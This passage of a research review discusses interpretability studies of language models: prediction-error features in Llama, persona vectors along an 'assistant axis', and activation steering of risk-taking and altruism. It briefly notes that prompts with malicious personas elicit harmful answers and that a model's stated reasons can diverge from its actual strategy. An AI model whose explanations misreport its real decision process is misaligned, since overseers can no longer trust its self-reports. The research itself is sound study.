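In another task, Llama read the moves of 50 simple learning programs in a grid and predicted what they would do next. Some of Llama's features correlated with the programs' own prediction errors, and switching off four of these features made its predictions worse. So Llama can track the errors of a player it is only watching. In a third task, described in the preprint by Demircan and colleagues, Llama predicted the next word in a random walk through 15 linked words. This task had no player and no rewards, yet one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with a temporal-difference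 error. Switching it off reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was 25%.

Error-like signals appear in the network when it processes a list of words, which makes them less likely to belong to a character's personal way of learning. They look more like part of how the network predicts sequences in general. However, the researchers trained new autoencoders for each task, so they can't say whether the same mechanism produced these signals in all three tasks.

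The study also reveals nothing about the size of Llama's learning rate. Demircan and colleagues set α to 0.1 in the first two comparison learners and 0.05 in the third. In a bandit task, even a perfect match with one learner's errors would hardly narrow down α. On a machine with constant odds, once the estimates have settled, the prediction errors of two learners with rates a and b have a correlation of

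[1 + ab / (a + b − ab)] / √[4 / ((2 − a)(2 − b))]

For learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3 this is 0.97, because both sets of errors mostly follow the same payouts. The two-step game is more informative in principle because its payouts were fixed in the standard version, so a fast learner's errors should disappear sooner than a slow learner's.

### Characters as positions in a shared space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how networks encode the characters themselves. They used three chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B, the model that played the foraging game. The models answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, with five prompts per role. The questions covered topics such as people who take credit for others' work. Another language model checked which answers were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations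 over those answers to get a vector for each role, or two vectors if the chat model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part.

They next used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among several hundred vectors. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

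The default assistant therefore has a place among the other characters, as expected under the simulator view. The small number of directions also fits a shared mechanism with adjustable settings better than a separate mechanism for every role. But the role vectors are averages over answers to questions and don't show how a character learns. The network could also use a few numbers that identify the character to switch between separate mechanisms, and the 30% of variation that these directions don't explain could include whatever affects learning.

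To find out whether chat training creates these directions, Lu and colleagues gave the chat version's answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The components were nearly identical in the two versions. Since both were processing the same text, this shows that the base model distinguishes the roles, though it might not play them in the same way. The researchers also steered two base models by adding a vector to the activations while the network ran. Steering towards the assistant made the models more likely to complete "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant might. This fits the persona selection model's account of where the assistant comes from.

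Steering the chat models changed who they claimed to be. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed in China. When it was steered away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

In Qwen and Llama, the researchers also limited how far the activations could move away from the assistant. This cut harmful answers to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60% and left scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and other abilities about the same. But the limit probably changed little in those tests, because the activations are already near where it would keep them when an assistant answers ordinary test questions. The stable scores are therefore weak evidence that the characters share their abilities and differ only in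 adjustable traits.

### One learner under several personas

Demircan and colleagues began their prompt for the two-step task with "You are an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and tried no other role. Lu and colleagues tried 275 roles, but not on a task that involved learning from reward. Telling the three arrangements apart requires measuring a value-learning signal under several personas in one model, which neither study did.

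The two methods could be combined. Llama would play one bandit game under several personas, and a single autoencoder trained on all the games would supply a feature for estimated value and another for prediction error. The experimenter could then calculate

change in the value feature / size of the error feature

after each payout. Features have arbitrary units, so this ratio wouldn't equal α, but it should rise and fall with α if the network learns by correcting errors. If the ratio shifted with the persona, as the fitted learning rate did in the foraging game, the personas would be adjusting a shared mechanism. If the ratio stayed the same, they would be acting on the choice and not on the learning. Evidence for separate mechanisms would be an error feature that one character needed in order to learn and another didn't.

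The ratio would be meaningless if Llama just took a weighted average of the past payouts in the list. The experimenter would then have to measure how strongly each payout affects the value feature and check whether the effect weakens faster with the payout's age under some personas.

### Bold words and bold choices

Several researchers have changed a model's disposition toward risk from inside the network, without a persona in the prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares many ways of finding a direction for boldness. Most subtract the activations produced by a cautious text from those produced by a bold one. The researchers added each direction to the activations of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models filled in questionnaires and played two games. In one game, the model was told how many of 32 cards carried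 a loss and gave the number it would turn over. In the other, it gave the number of times it would pump up a balloon that could burst at any time.

The table gives the median effects as multiples of the spread that random directions produce. The researchers treated an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 times that spread.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
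|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk questionnaire) |

Directions derived from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as bolder, but did not reliably make their choices bolder in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions derived from a model's own choices made its choices bolder, but not its self-descriptions. Instructions seemed to affect both, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed cues such as references to large quantities. Combining two directions shifted self-descriptions and choices in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of attempts.

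On the simulator view, a bold character should both talk and act boldly, so these results count against a single trait that governs everything the character does. They also don't support a general risk setting in the network, because a direction taken from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other, as the summary version would predict.

The models were small, however, and nobody fitted a θ to their single choices. In Okada and colleagues' much larger Llama, Big Five personas did change θ. The researchers who steered the smaller models repeated their tests with three unrelated personas, including a makeup artist and a web developer. Their main results pool these conditions, so those results can't show whether a direction works equally well for each character.

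Generosity seems to carry over better. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a direction from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and applies it to other games. In a game about trusting a partner with money, applying the direction raised the average investment from 16.4% of the player's funds to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the average to 2.8%. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, also steered altruism successfully but found that a model's stated reasons could differ from its strategy. Their directions for a player's own behaviour and for its expectations of others were partly distinct, so a network may encode the player whose role it takes somewhat differently from the other players.

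### Why steering a choice is not enough

If steering raises a fitted θ, that doesn't show that the network contains a θ. Suppose a player with θ = 0.7 and β = 1 can take $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The sure amount is worth 4^0.7 = 2.64 and the gamble 0.5 × 10^0.7 = 2.51, so the player gambles 47% of the time. A researcher then adds a steering direction that raises the log-odds of the word "gamble" by 1.13, whatever the stakes. The player now gambles 73% of the time, as a player with θ = 1 would. Fitting θ with β held at 1 would therefore give a value of about 1, and the player would seem to have changed from risk-averse to risk-neutral, although the exponent is still 0.7.

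Larger stakes would expose the mistake. Given a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, the steered player gambles 61% of the time, while a player with θ = 1 almost always gambles. An experimenter who steers a model and refits θ therefore needs to use gambles of very different sizes.

The direction with the largest effect in the table has a related problem. To find it, the researchers compared situations in which the model was inclined to take many cards with those in which it was inclined to take few. Those situations also differed in how dangerous and profitable the cards were. The direction may therefore raise the model's estimate of how safe the game is without making the model more tolerant of danger. In the equations for the foraging game, that would change V, the estimated safety, and not θ.

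Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, directly studied assigned traits by having Llama 3.1-8B play the dictator game as a man or woman aged 20 to 60. The prompts varied in whether the model could take money as well as give it, and whether it would meet the other player afterwards. In 571 of 1,000 trials, it correctly worked out what both players would end up with. In those trials, it gave either half (65%) or nothing.

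To find the vector for age, Ma subtracted the average activations at age 20 from those at age 40, then removed any overlap with the vectors for the other variables. A decision vector, d, came from comparing trials in which the model gave $10 with trials in which it gave nothing. Ma then took the part of each trait vector v that lies along d,

(v · d / |d|²) × d

and added a multiple of it to the activations. Ma reports that this can substantially change how a trait relates to the decision, and regards the intervention as specific to the trait.

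The formula casts doubt on that last claim. The part in brackets is a single number, so within a layer the added vector is always a multiple of d, whether v stands for age or gender. The trait determines only the size and sign of that multiple. Because d is associated with giving, moving the activations along it should change how much the model gives, even if the trait itself has no influence.

v · d is more informative before anything is added, because it measures how far a change of persona already moves the network towards giving. By this measure, the difference between giving and taking was so large that Ma also plotted the other variables without it to make them easier to see.

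A network can also encode something that it barely uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) reads models' beliefs about their opponents from their activations, such as how good a card the opponent holds in a simple form of poker. It reports that changing these beliefs within the activations had only a weak effect on what the models did. So even if a network clearly encodes a learning rate, that rate might have little to do with its choices.

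The error feature that Demircan and colleagues found makes a stricter test possible. An experimenter could halve the feature throughout a bandit game and refit the equations. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, halving every prediction error has the same effect on the estimates as halving α, so the fitted α should fall from, say, 0.4 to about 0.2. If it did, and returned to 0.4 when the scaling stopped, while β stayed the same, α would describe a step in the network's computation. Repeating the test with a second persona would show whether both characters depend on that step.
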